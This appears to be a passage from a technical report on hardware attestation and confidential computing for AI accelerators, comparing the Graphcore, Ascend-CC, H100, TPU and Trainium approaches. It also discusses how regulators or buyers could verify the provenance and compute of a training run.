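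Vaswani and colleagues used a development board and wrote that "significant work remains" before production. They described certificates that Graphcore would issue for a commercial board, so outsiders had no working public certificate system to rely on. A peer-reviewed version, *Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator* (2023), followed a year later. It is unclear whether Graphcore ever sold an IPU with these features enabled.

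### Ascend-CC on Huawei's NPU

ITX required changes to the chip. *ASCEND-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) tried to get similar protection from an existing accelerator, Huawei's Ascend 910A neural processing unit (NPU), by changing only its firmware and software. The 910A already had a secret key in its fuses and a way to control the host's access to its memory.

Ascend-CC involves a model owner, a data owner and a cloud provider, none of whom trusts the others. The owners trust only the NPU and assume that everything on the host may be hostile, including the operating system, the NPU's driver and PyTorch, a framework for building AI models. Dhar and colleagues exclude side channels, such as inferring secrets from a chip's timing, and attacks that only stop the service.

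#### Firmware and task attestation

At boot, the NPU accepts only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, and it measures that firmware. The model owner and the data owner receive the signed measurement when they agree on encryption keys with the NPU, so they can refuse outdated firmware.

Good firmware is not enough, because the host still gives the NPU its instructions. The NPU runs a model as a series of tasks, such as matrix multiplications, and each task points to a program in memory. A hostile host could insert a task that copies the model's weights into the output. Ascend-CC guards against this with message authentication codes, short codes that only someone with the right secret key can compute:

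1. The model owner encrypts the model and computes a code over its programs in their correct order.
2. The host loads the encrypted model and sends the data owner the memory address of each program.
3. The data owner returns codes for the list of addresses and for the model owner's code.
4. When the host orders the NPU to run the model, the NPU first cuts off the host's access to the relevant memory.
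5. The NPU recomputes the codes from the tasks and programs it has received, and stops if they do not match.
6. If they match, the NPU decrypts the weights and runs the model. It encrypts the output for the data owner before the host can read it.

This procedure protects the two owners well but gives an auditor little evidence. Each code is made with a key that the NPU and the owner share, so an auditor who saw the code later could not tell which of them had produced it. A Graphcore report, by contrast, carries a public-key signature that an auditor could check without having taken part in the job.

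Dhar and colleagues also assume that the cloud provider has a certificate system that the owners use to confirm that the NPU is genuine. This fits poorly with a threat model in which the provider is untrusted. A dishonest provider could certify a key of its own and imitate an NPU in software, unless the owners also required the manufacturer's signature.

#### Measured overheads

Ascend-CC slowed inference by 16% with GPT-Neo, a small language model with 125 million parameters, on an input of 50 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The overhead fell to 0.91% at about 2,000 tokens. With an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, it was 0.028% at the same length. The computation grows much faster than the amount of data to encrypt, so the delay from encryption becomes hard to notice.

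Loading GPT-Neo took 50% to 71% longer, though the normal loading time is only about a quarter of a second. The researchers saw no measurable difference for the Llama models, which take far longer to load.

Dhar and colleagues ran one input at a time and measured only inference. They write that the usual training workflow would stay the same, but they report no training results. The largest model they tested had 13 billion parameters and ran out of memory on inputs longer than about 2,000 tokens. They do not mention a product based on Ascend-CC, and its later history is as unclear as ITX's.

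They argue that the approach extends to TPUs, which also run models as a series of tasks, but they did not test this. If they are right, the maker of an accelerator with a suitable root of trust might be able to add much of this protection through a firmware update.

### NVIDIA's H100 as a commercial comparison

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) traces how an H100 produces its signed report. Unlike either prototype, the GPU needs a TEE on the host. Verification software inside the customer's confidential virtual machine collects a chain of five certificates, two from the GPU and three from its driver. The software replaces the root certificate with its own copy, because a hostile driver could supply a false one, and checks with an NVIDIA service whether any certificate has been revoked.

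The GPU then signs a report with 64 measurement records. The software downloads signed reference values from NVIDIA and compares them with the report.

| Question | Graphcore prototype | Ascend-CC | NVIDIA H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can an outsider make a fresh request? | Yes, with a new public key for each run | Yes, by agreeing on new keys with the NPU | Yes, through software in the customer's virtual machine |
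| Is there a public root certificate? | Planned | Assumed, with the system run by the cloud provider | Yes, from NVIDIA |
| Are there published reference values? | Planned | Not described | Yes, from NVIDIA |
| Does the evidence cover the accelerator? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does it cover the workload? | Yes in the design, but the prototype did not check the program | The NPU checks it but gives third parties no report | Not in the GPU's report |

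NVIDIA has built the certificates and reference values that an outside verifier needs to make use of a signature. The two prototypes lacked these, but did more than NVIDIA to connect the evidence to a particular job.

### What independent examiners found

The security company CENSUS tested H100s on Google Cloud before their general release, on machines with Intel TDX. CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) reports that the main attestation procedures worked as expected. The testers built their own operating-system image, predicted some of the image's measurements and found a matching value in the signed evidence.

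The testers could not examine everything behind the other measurements. Google provides a tool for checking the hash of the first firmware that runs in the virtual machine, but not the firmware's source code, so a customer can confirm that the machine booted Google's firmware without learning what it does. The testers also could not rebuild the TDX module, Intel's software that isolates virtual machines, so they had to accept its hash as a "black-box value".

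Intel publishes the source code and build instructions for the program that signs TDX evidence. CENSUS compiled the code, and the result had the same hash as Intel's official version. A vendor can therefore let outsiders check at least some of its security software this way.

CENSUS also found that much depends on the vendors' honesty. Intel can derive the private key that certifies each processor's attestation key, so it could sign altered evidence with a valid certificate chain, though CENSUS calls this unlikely. Customers who use Intel's verification service also have to compare its verdict with the original evidence. Otherwise, they are trusting the service instead of the hardware. The testers found a bug in that service, judged it accidental and reported it to Intel.

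Combining evidence from the processor and the GPU was difficult. Intel offers a way to check both together, but it did not work on Google Cloud at the time. The testers wrote their own substitute:

1. An outside client sends a nonce to a server program in the virtual machine.
2. The program creates a certificate and puts its hash, along with the nonce, into the Intel evidence.
3. The client checks this evidence and opens an encrypted connection to the holder of that certificate.
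4. The program challenges the GPU with a nonce of its own and returns a signed token, which the client checks with NVIDIA's attestation service.

The client therefore chose the nonce for the processor but not for the GPU. It had to trust the program in the virtual machine to query the right GPU honestly, which is safe only if the processor's evidence covers that program.

The GPU's report also leaves out the driver, which runs inside the customer's virtual machine. A malicious driver could interfere with the encrypted session between the virtual machine and the GPU, and the report would still show approved firmware. CENSUS recommends checking the driver as part of the processor's attestation of the virtual machine, for example by verifying the files on the virtual machine's disk. The same advice would apply to a TPU or Trainium chip whose driver can affect its security.

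Gu and colleagues studied the GPU's protections more closely and had similar trouble with closed code. They read every address in a 16 MB region through which a host can control an H100. Confidential mode hid almost all of it, but 1,042 locations still returned data. NVIDIA has not documented most of the GPU's registers, so the researchers could not tell whether this exposure was harmful.

They also found that the GPU and its driver encrypt the contents of their commands but leave some surrounding information readable. A hostile host could read this information and, in some cases, reorder commands or make the GPU skip or repeat them. The researchers could not fully assess NVIDIA's CUDA software, which launches programs on the GPU, because much of it is closed-source. They reported all their findings to NVIDIA. These flaws affect data and commands after the GPU has passed its check, so a valid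 report would not reveal that someone was exploiting them.

### From one chip to a training cluster

The experiments show that an accelerator can produce evidence for an outsider, and that the overhead can be small on one chip. None was run on a cluster. Gu and colleagues had a server with eight H100s but could use only one at a time in confidential mode. By comparison, the largest Ironwood system has 9,216 TPUs.

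The low overheads may not carry over to a cluster, where chips training one model constantly exchange data, because these tests did not include encrypted traffic between accelerators. When NVIDIA later allowed several H100s to work together in a protected mode, it left the links between them unencrypted for speed, according to Gu and colleagues. NVIDIA was expected to add encryption for these links in its next generation, Blackwell.

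A verifier who only wants to know what firmware and software the chips booted can avoid most of this overhead, because the chips would have to sign measurements but not encrypt the traffic between them. Signing takes little time compared with a training run of several weeks. Without encryption or some other protection, though, an operator could tamper with the data on the links between chips after every chip had passed its check.

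Restarts also become harder at scale. In the ITX design, all parties have to send secrets to the CCU again whenever a job resumes from a checkpoint. This is manageable for one board, but in a cluster where hardware fails often, each party would need an automatic service to check new evidence and release keys at any hour. Vaswani and colleagues also leave open how to prove that a job has resumed from its latest checkpoint rather than an older one.

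### When the operator also makes the chip

Both prototypes treat the cloud provider as a possible attacker and the chip as trustworthy. That makes sense if a cloud company buys IPUs from Graphcore, but less so for Huawei, which makes Ascend chips and rents them out through its own cloud. A Huawei cloud customer would have to distrust Huawei as the operator while trusting its firmware and keys.

In the ITX prototype, for example, an ordinary operator could not exploit the weakness in the bootloader because it could not sign a malicious version. A company that was both maker and operator could sign one, install it and produce reports naming the approved firmware. The safer variant would prevent this deception, but not a false certificate from the company's certificate authority.

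NVIDIA's GPUs on Google Cloud don't test this situation either, because NVIDIA doesn't run the machines. Google both makes and operates the accelerator in TPU 8tx, so it could be the first commercial test. Customers would still have to trust Google not to build a hidden channel into the silicon, as NCC Group argued about Private AI Compute. But they could check much more of the firmware if Google published source code that compiled to binaries matching the measured hashes, as Intel did for the program that CENSUS rebuilt.

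## What can be proved about a training run on these chips

A company that buys an AI model, or a regulator that supervises one, may want to know its provenance, a checkable record of where the developer trained it, with what code and from what inputs. The developer might say, "This checkpoint came from this run on these chips." (A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.) No single signature could prove the developer's statement, because it combines seven claims that need different evidence.

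### Seven claims in one sentence

- Genuine chip: every accelerator that answers a challenge is real hardware of the stated type, not software imitating it.
- Approved chip firmware: the accelerators booted firmware that the verifier recognises.
- Approved host software: the servers attached to the accelerators booted an operating system and driver that the verifier recognises.
- Stated training code: the servers ran the training program that the developer named.
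- Stated data and settings: the program read the named data files, started from the named checkpoint or from nothing, and used the named model size and number of steps.
- Checkpoint digest: the weights that the program produced have the same hash as the checkpoint the developer handed over.
- Full coverage: the evidence includes every chip that took part in the run, and none that did not.

Any of these claims can be false while the others are true. A developer could run the stated code on genuine chips for three months and then hand over a different model. The claims also cover less than they may seem to. A hash of a data file shows that the file is the one the developer named, but someone has to read the file to find out whether it contains pirated books.

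Few people need all seven. A regulator who enforces a limit on training compute cares most that the chips are genuine and that all of them are reported, because a thousand unreported chips matter more than an outdated driver. A publisher with a copyright complaint cares about the training data, and a developer worried about theft of its weights cares about the firmware.

### The claims on five kinds of machine

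In the table, "outsider" means someone other than the operator could check the claim with evidence from a documented interface. "Operator only" means the operator's own systems can check it. "Not documented" means no published account describes who can check it, or how. The last column describes a hypothetical accelerator with Caliptra whose maker and operator let customers request its quotes.

| Claim | Rented TPU (Ironwood) | TPU in Private AI Compute | TPU 8tx as announced | Trainium2 instance | Caliptra chip with exposed quotes |
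|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine chip | Operator only | Operator only | Not documented | Not documented | Outsider |
| Approved chip firmware | Operator only | Operator only | Not documented | Not documented | Outsider, for firmware that the chip reports |
| Approved host software | Operator only | Operator only | Not documented | Outsider | Not documented |
| Stated training code | Not documented | Operator only, for the program that serves the model | Not documented | Outsider, if the machine image contains it | Not documented |
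| Stated data and settings | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented | Outsider, if the program records them | Not documented |
| Checkpoint digest | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented | Outsider, if the program computes it | Not documented |
| Full coverage | Operator only | Operator only | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented |

For a rented TPU, the "operator only" entries assume that Google applies its fleet attestation to TPUs, which is likely, though Google has not said so outright. Google's policy for each machine should let Google detect a missing or substituted chip, but Google has no comparable way to vouch for a customer's training code. Customers have root access to their TPU virtual machines and can run any code there, according to Google Cloud's *TPU machines in accelerator-optimized machine family*.

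Private AI Compute only runs trained models, so it could not produce a training record in its present form. It is still the best public example of Google attesting to the software on a TPU as well as to the machine. The Hacker News' *Google Launches 'Private AI Compute'* (2025) reports that the service allows only signed, authorised code.

TPU 8tx has "not documented" in every row, although AMD describes a check of each accelerator's identity and security configuration. If customers receive the signed reply from this check, the first row, and perhaps the second, will change to "outsider". That would help mainly with the smaller jobs for which Google Cloud recommends the 8tx.

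The Trainium column has the most entries marked "outsider", but all of them depend on a document that AWS signs. An outsider can check these claims without AWS's permission but still has to trust AWS.

A machine that offered both AWS's document and a Caliptra quote would have documented support for everything in the table except full coverage. AWS's document identifies the host's software and can carry a digest, while the quote identifies the accelerator and its firmware. No cloud company has announced such a machine, but most of the parts exist.

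### A run on 4,096 accelerators

Suppose a developer trains a model on 4,096 Ironwood TPUs. Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* lists four chips per host, so the run uses 4,096 / 4 = 1,024 hosts. An outsider who wanted evidence from every host and chip would need 1,024 host documents and 4,096 accelerator quotes, or 5,120 signed replies in total. Software such as Google's JAX framework shows each Ironwood chip as two devices, so a program that counted devices instead of chips would report 8,192.

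The next table shows how many replies an outsider could collect, assuming that a Trainium2 instance has 16 chips, as AWS states for the first generation.

| Machines | Hosts | Host documents | Accelerator quotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ironwood TPUs rented from Google Cloud | 1,024 | None documented | None documented |
| Trainium2 instances | 256 | 256 | None documented |
| Hypothetical hosts with four Caliptra chips each and documents like AWS's | 1,024 | 1,024 | 4,096 |

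The amount of data is manageable. The register values and post-quantum signature in a Caliptra quote take up 6,163 bytes, so all 4,096 quotes come to about 25 MB, plus certificates. Requesting new quotes every day of a 90-day run would bring the total to about 2.3 GB, far less than one checkpoint of a large model.

Keeping track of the machines is harder because some hosts will fail over 90 days and the operator will replace them. The verifier needs evidence from each replacement before it joins the run, so it will collect more than 5,120 pieces of evidence in total, even if each machine supplies evidence only once.

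#### What a digest adds

Suppose the hosts can produce documents like AWS's, which have room for 1,024 bytes of the customer's own data. When training ends, each host saves its share of the checkpoint and computes a 48-byte hash of it. Together the 1,024 hashes take up 49,152 bytes, too many for the field, so the training program hashes the whole list:

*D* = *H*(*d₁* ‖ *d₂* ‖ … ‖ *d₁₀₂₄*)

Here *dᵢ* is the hash of host *i*'s share and *D* is the digest of the whole checkpoint. The program puts *D* in the field and requests a signed document. Anyone who later receives the checkpoint in the same 1,024 pieces can recompute *D* and compare it with the signed value.

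The digest *D* links the documents to one particular checkpoint. Without it, they show only that 1,024 servers booted certain software. The signature shows only that attested software reported *D*. This supports provenance only if the verifier knows that the software computes *D* from the weights of the run.

Suppose one program trains a model, hashes the weights in memory and reports the hash, while a second program can also hash an uploaded file. A developer could train a model on unregistered chips, upload it to the second program and receive a valid document. The two programs would have different boot measurements, but a verifier who had not read their source code would not know which measurement to accept. The same problem arises if an administrator can log in and enter a hash manually.

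Restarts create another gap, because long runs stop and resume from saved checkpoints, and a developer could swap the weights between sessions. To reveal a swap, the program can report a digest of the checkpoint it loaded and a digest of the one it saved in each session. The verifier then checks that each session began with the digest that ended the previous one. If the document for day 40 is missing, nobody outside can rule out that the developer substituted another model overnight. The field has room for both digests, a hash of the settings and a hash of the list of data files, which together take up 192 bytes.

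The host that reports *D* also depends on results from 1,023 others. A verifier could collect a document from each host, or the training program could refuse to exchange data with any host that lacked a valid document, as the servers in Private AI Compute do with credentials. The verifier would then need only one document for the whole group, if it trusts the program to check properly.

None of this shows what the accelerators did. A chip with altered firmware could return slightly wrong numbers, and the host would still correctly hash the resulting weights. The 4,096 quotes would solve most of this problem. Each host could include a hash of its four chips' quotes in its own document, which would link the chips to that host. The verifier would still have to trust that the host's software queried the right chips.

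### Whether the operator's word is enough

Arguably, all this evidence is unnecessary for most commercial purposes. A bank that buys a model usually worries that the developer has misled it, not that the cloud company has falsified records. The cloud company has signed contracts, admits auditors and would lose customers if it lied. The bank already relies on such assurances for its payroll and its customers' accounts. It could reasonably spend its money on testing the model instead of checking 5,120 signatures.

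This argument is strong for Trainium2 because the bank can check AWS's document and AWS has little reason to help the developer cheat. The remaining weakness is the firmware on the Trainium chips, but the bank is much more likely to lose money in other ways.

The argument is weaker for a rented TPU. Google can vouch for the chips, their firmware and the number of machines, but that does not connect the machines to the developer's checkpoint. The bank depends on the developer, whom it already had reason to doubt, for the code, the data and the digest. An auditor could inspect the developer's training logs, but the developer wrote those too.

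Billing records can provide some evidence of a training run's size. A 90-day run on 4,096 chips uses about 8.8 million chip-hours, which should appear on the cloud company's invoices. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates such records as usable today, along with classifiers that recognise AI training from power and network activity. These classifiers were 95% accurate in one set of tests, but nobody has systematically tested them against a developer trying to disguise a job. These methods can show that a training run of about the right size took place, but not which model it produced.

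Buyers should also ask what a seller means by "attestation". RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* lists processor TEEs alongside commercial AI governance platforms, and cites a vendor that uses "attestation" for documents recording a model's approved use. Such a document may be useful for an annual review, but it is a company's statement about itself and involves no hardware measurement. RAND also lists AICert, Mithril Security's tool for tracing how a model was trained, and warns that it was unfinished in August 2025 and unfit for production.

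Operator assurance fails if the operator is also the developer. Google trains Gemini on TPUs that it designs and runs, so "operator only" in the table means Google checks its own work. A contract between Google Cloud and Google DeepMind would give an outsider no assurance.

#### Regulators and treaty partners

Regulators have a stronger reason to want independent evidence, because the developer may gain by misleading them. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. At the peak speed Google Cloud lists for 16-bit arithmetic, 4,096 Ironwood chips would pass that threshold in about 12 days. At a more realistic 40% of peak, they would take about a month. A developer close to the threshold could therefore avoid the duties by leaving a few weeks of training out of its report.

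Ansari finds that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on compute figures that developers report themselves. None of them has an independent technical way to verify those figures or to confirm that a developer has disclosed every relevant run. By this standard, an operator's statement without supporting evidence is also a self-report.

The problem is worse between rival states. If two governments agreed to limit training, each would suspect that the other could order its cloud companies to sign false statements. An ordinary customer can trust evidence from an NVIDIA GPU in a Google data centre more because it involves two companies, but a foreign government might not consider two American companies independent of each other.

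Very little in the table helps these governments. If a cloud company runs its own accelerators, even the "outsider" entries depend on that company's signatures or certificates. An operator with physical access to a server may also be able to extract a processor's attestation key and sign anything with it.

However, a national regulator needs less proof than a treaty partner because it can demand documents, question employees under oath and fine a company for a false statement. A treaty partner has none of these powers over a foreign company. A signed statement from the operator is useful to a regulator because it identifies exactly what the company claimed and who is liable if the claim was untrue.

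Ansari also argues against demanding perfect security. The paper compares AI verification to nuclear inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which tries to make the diversion of nuclear material likely to be noticed but does not claim to make it impossible. By that standard, evidence from an operator's own chip has some value if faking it would take many people and leave traces. But it would have to be one source among several, since a government that controls the chip maker, the operator and the signing keys could suppress many of those traces.

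A commercial buyer can reasonably rely on the operator if the buyer trusts the cloud company and the host attests to the training software. The case for relying on the operator under a treaty is weak, and the independent evidence that would replace that reliance does not yet exist.

### Proposals for stronger hardware evidence

Ansari reviews 20 hardware mechanisms that governments might use to monitor AI computing, verify claims about it or enforce rules. Ansari gives the rating "requires R&D" to attestation on AI accelerators that is reliable enough for governance, to cryptographic proof of training, and to trusted counters that measure how much arithmetic a chip has done. Of the verification methods, Ansari considers only physical inspection of data centres fully deployable now.

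These ratings are based on published literature, using the more cautious view where sources disagree, so they can lag behind products. For example, Ansari writes that confidential computing on GPUs does not yet support jobs on several GPUs, but NVIDIA now supports such jobs within one server. The limit still applies to large training runs on Google Cloud, which did not support clusters of confidential GPU machines as of August 2026.

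#### Replaying part of the run

Proof-of-learning, which Ansari credits to Jia and colleagues, works without a signature from the accelerator. During training, the developer regularly saves checkpoints of the weights and records which data the program used next. A verifier later repeats the training between some consecutive checkpoints and checks whether the results agree with the saved weights. This jointly tests claims about the code, data, settings and weights, the claims that boot measurements cover worst.

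The verifier needs a lot of computing power. Repeating 1% of the 90-day run would take 4,096 chips just under a day. On 512 chips it would take about a week, if the job could run on so few and the time grew in proportion. The verifier also needs access to the weights and the data, which a developer will want to keep secret. Ansari describes a proposal by Shavit in which the two sides do the replay on a neutral cluster that both trust.

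Shavit also proposes that the chips' firmware hash the weights during training and either store the hashes or send them to a server that the verifier trusts. Inspectors would examine the records of a sample of chips. The hashes would stop a developer from inventing a training history afterwards, but only if the verifier could trust the firmware that recorded them. Replay therefore works better with attestation. Ansari notes that nobody has yet developed a version that is both efficient and provably secure.

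#### A processor that watches the accelerator

Petrie and colleagues propose a design called FlexHEG, which adds a "guarantee processor" next to the AI chip. All instructions and data entering or leaving the chip would pass through this processor, and a tamper-proof enclosure would surround both. If someone broke in, the system would wipe its secrets or permanently disable itself. The guarantee processor could record how much computing a run used and hash its training data.

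Petrie and colleagues recommend an open design such as Caliptra for the guarantee processor, so that outsiders could examine the logic. This would give Caliptra a much larger role than it has today. The processor would sit in the path of the training data, so it could support the claims about data and the checkpoint digest.

The main disadvantages are cost and delay. Ansari notes that nobody has published how much the extra processor would slow the chip, and that relying on a single processor creates a single point of failure. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect early versions to compromise on security.

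Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that on-chip metering would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, then another 4 years to reach enough chips. If work began in 2026, enough chips would therefore have it between about 2031 and 2034. On-chip metering will never provide evidence about runs on today's TPUs and Trainium chips.

#### Checking where a chip is

Location checks are closer to use and would help with full coverage. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within one millisecond is at most 150 km away. Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

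Measuring the response delay would catch an operator who answered challenges with chips in another country, but not one who used chips in the next building. The delay gives no information about what the chip is computing.

### Options between an operator's promise and independent proof

Google and AWS could give outsiders more than they do now without designing a new chip.

The simplest step would be a signed attestation result for each run. Google's scheduler already checks its machines, so Google could state in a signed file that 1,024 hosts and 4,096 TPUs passed their checks at certain times, and list the firmware hashes it accepted. The customer could show the file to a buyer or a regulator, who would still have to trust Google to have made the checks and chosen acceptable firmware. But a former employee or a later audit could contradict such a specific statement much more easily than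 a general promise about security. If another company issued the result, as Intel can for some Google Cloud customers, the verifier would not be the company running the machines, but it would still depend on Google for reference values.

Operators could also publish the measurements of all approved firmware in a log that nobody can edit undetected. A log alone does not show what a machine ran, which is also the weakness of Google's digest ledger for Private AI Compute. If runs also produced signed results, an outsider could check that the firmware hashes in a result appear in the log. Google then could not secretly approve special firmware for one customer while reporting its hash honestly. Outsiders would still have to trust that the result described the real machines.

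An operator that considers its measurements too sensitive to publish could put them in escrow. It would collect the raw quotes and host documents during the run and deposit them, encrypted, with an auditor or another third party. The auditor would open them only under agreed conditions, such as a regulator's investigation. The public would have to trust the auditor's competence and honesty. The auditor would no longer depend on the operator's verdict, but would still rely on the chip maker (Google, for a TPU) and its keys.

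Escrowed evidence has to be fresh, and the auditor may not be available to send a nonce every day. The operator could instead have the chips sign a random number that an independent body publishes each morning, and publish a hash of the day's evidence each evening. The random number shows that the chips signed after it was published, and the hash shows that the evidence existed by the evening. The operator could not invent a clean record months later, when an investigation began. It could still leave a machine out of the evidence, so the auditor would need a separate list of the hosts in the run, for example from billing records.

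Physical inspection can test whether the chips that signed the escrowed quotes are the ones in the racks. An inspector might pick 300 of the 4,096 accelerators at random, connect to each directly and compare its identity with those in the quotes. If the operator had substituted 1% of the chips, the inspector would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one, but if it had substituted a single chip, the chance would be only 7%. The inspection would probably catch a developer who did much of its training on undeclared hardware, but would probably miss one who altered a single chip to copy the weights.
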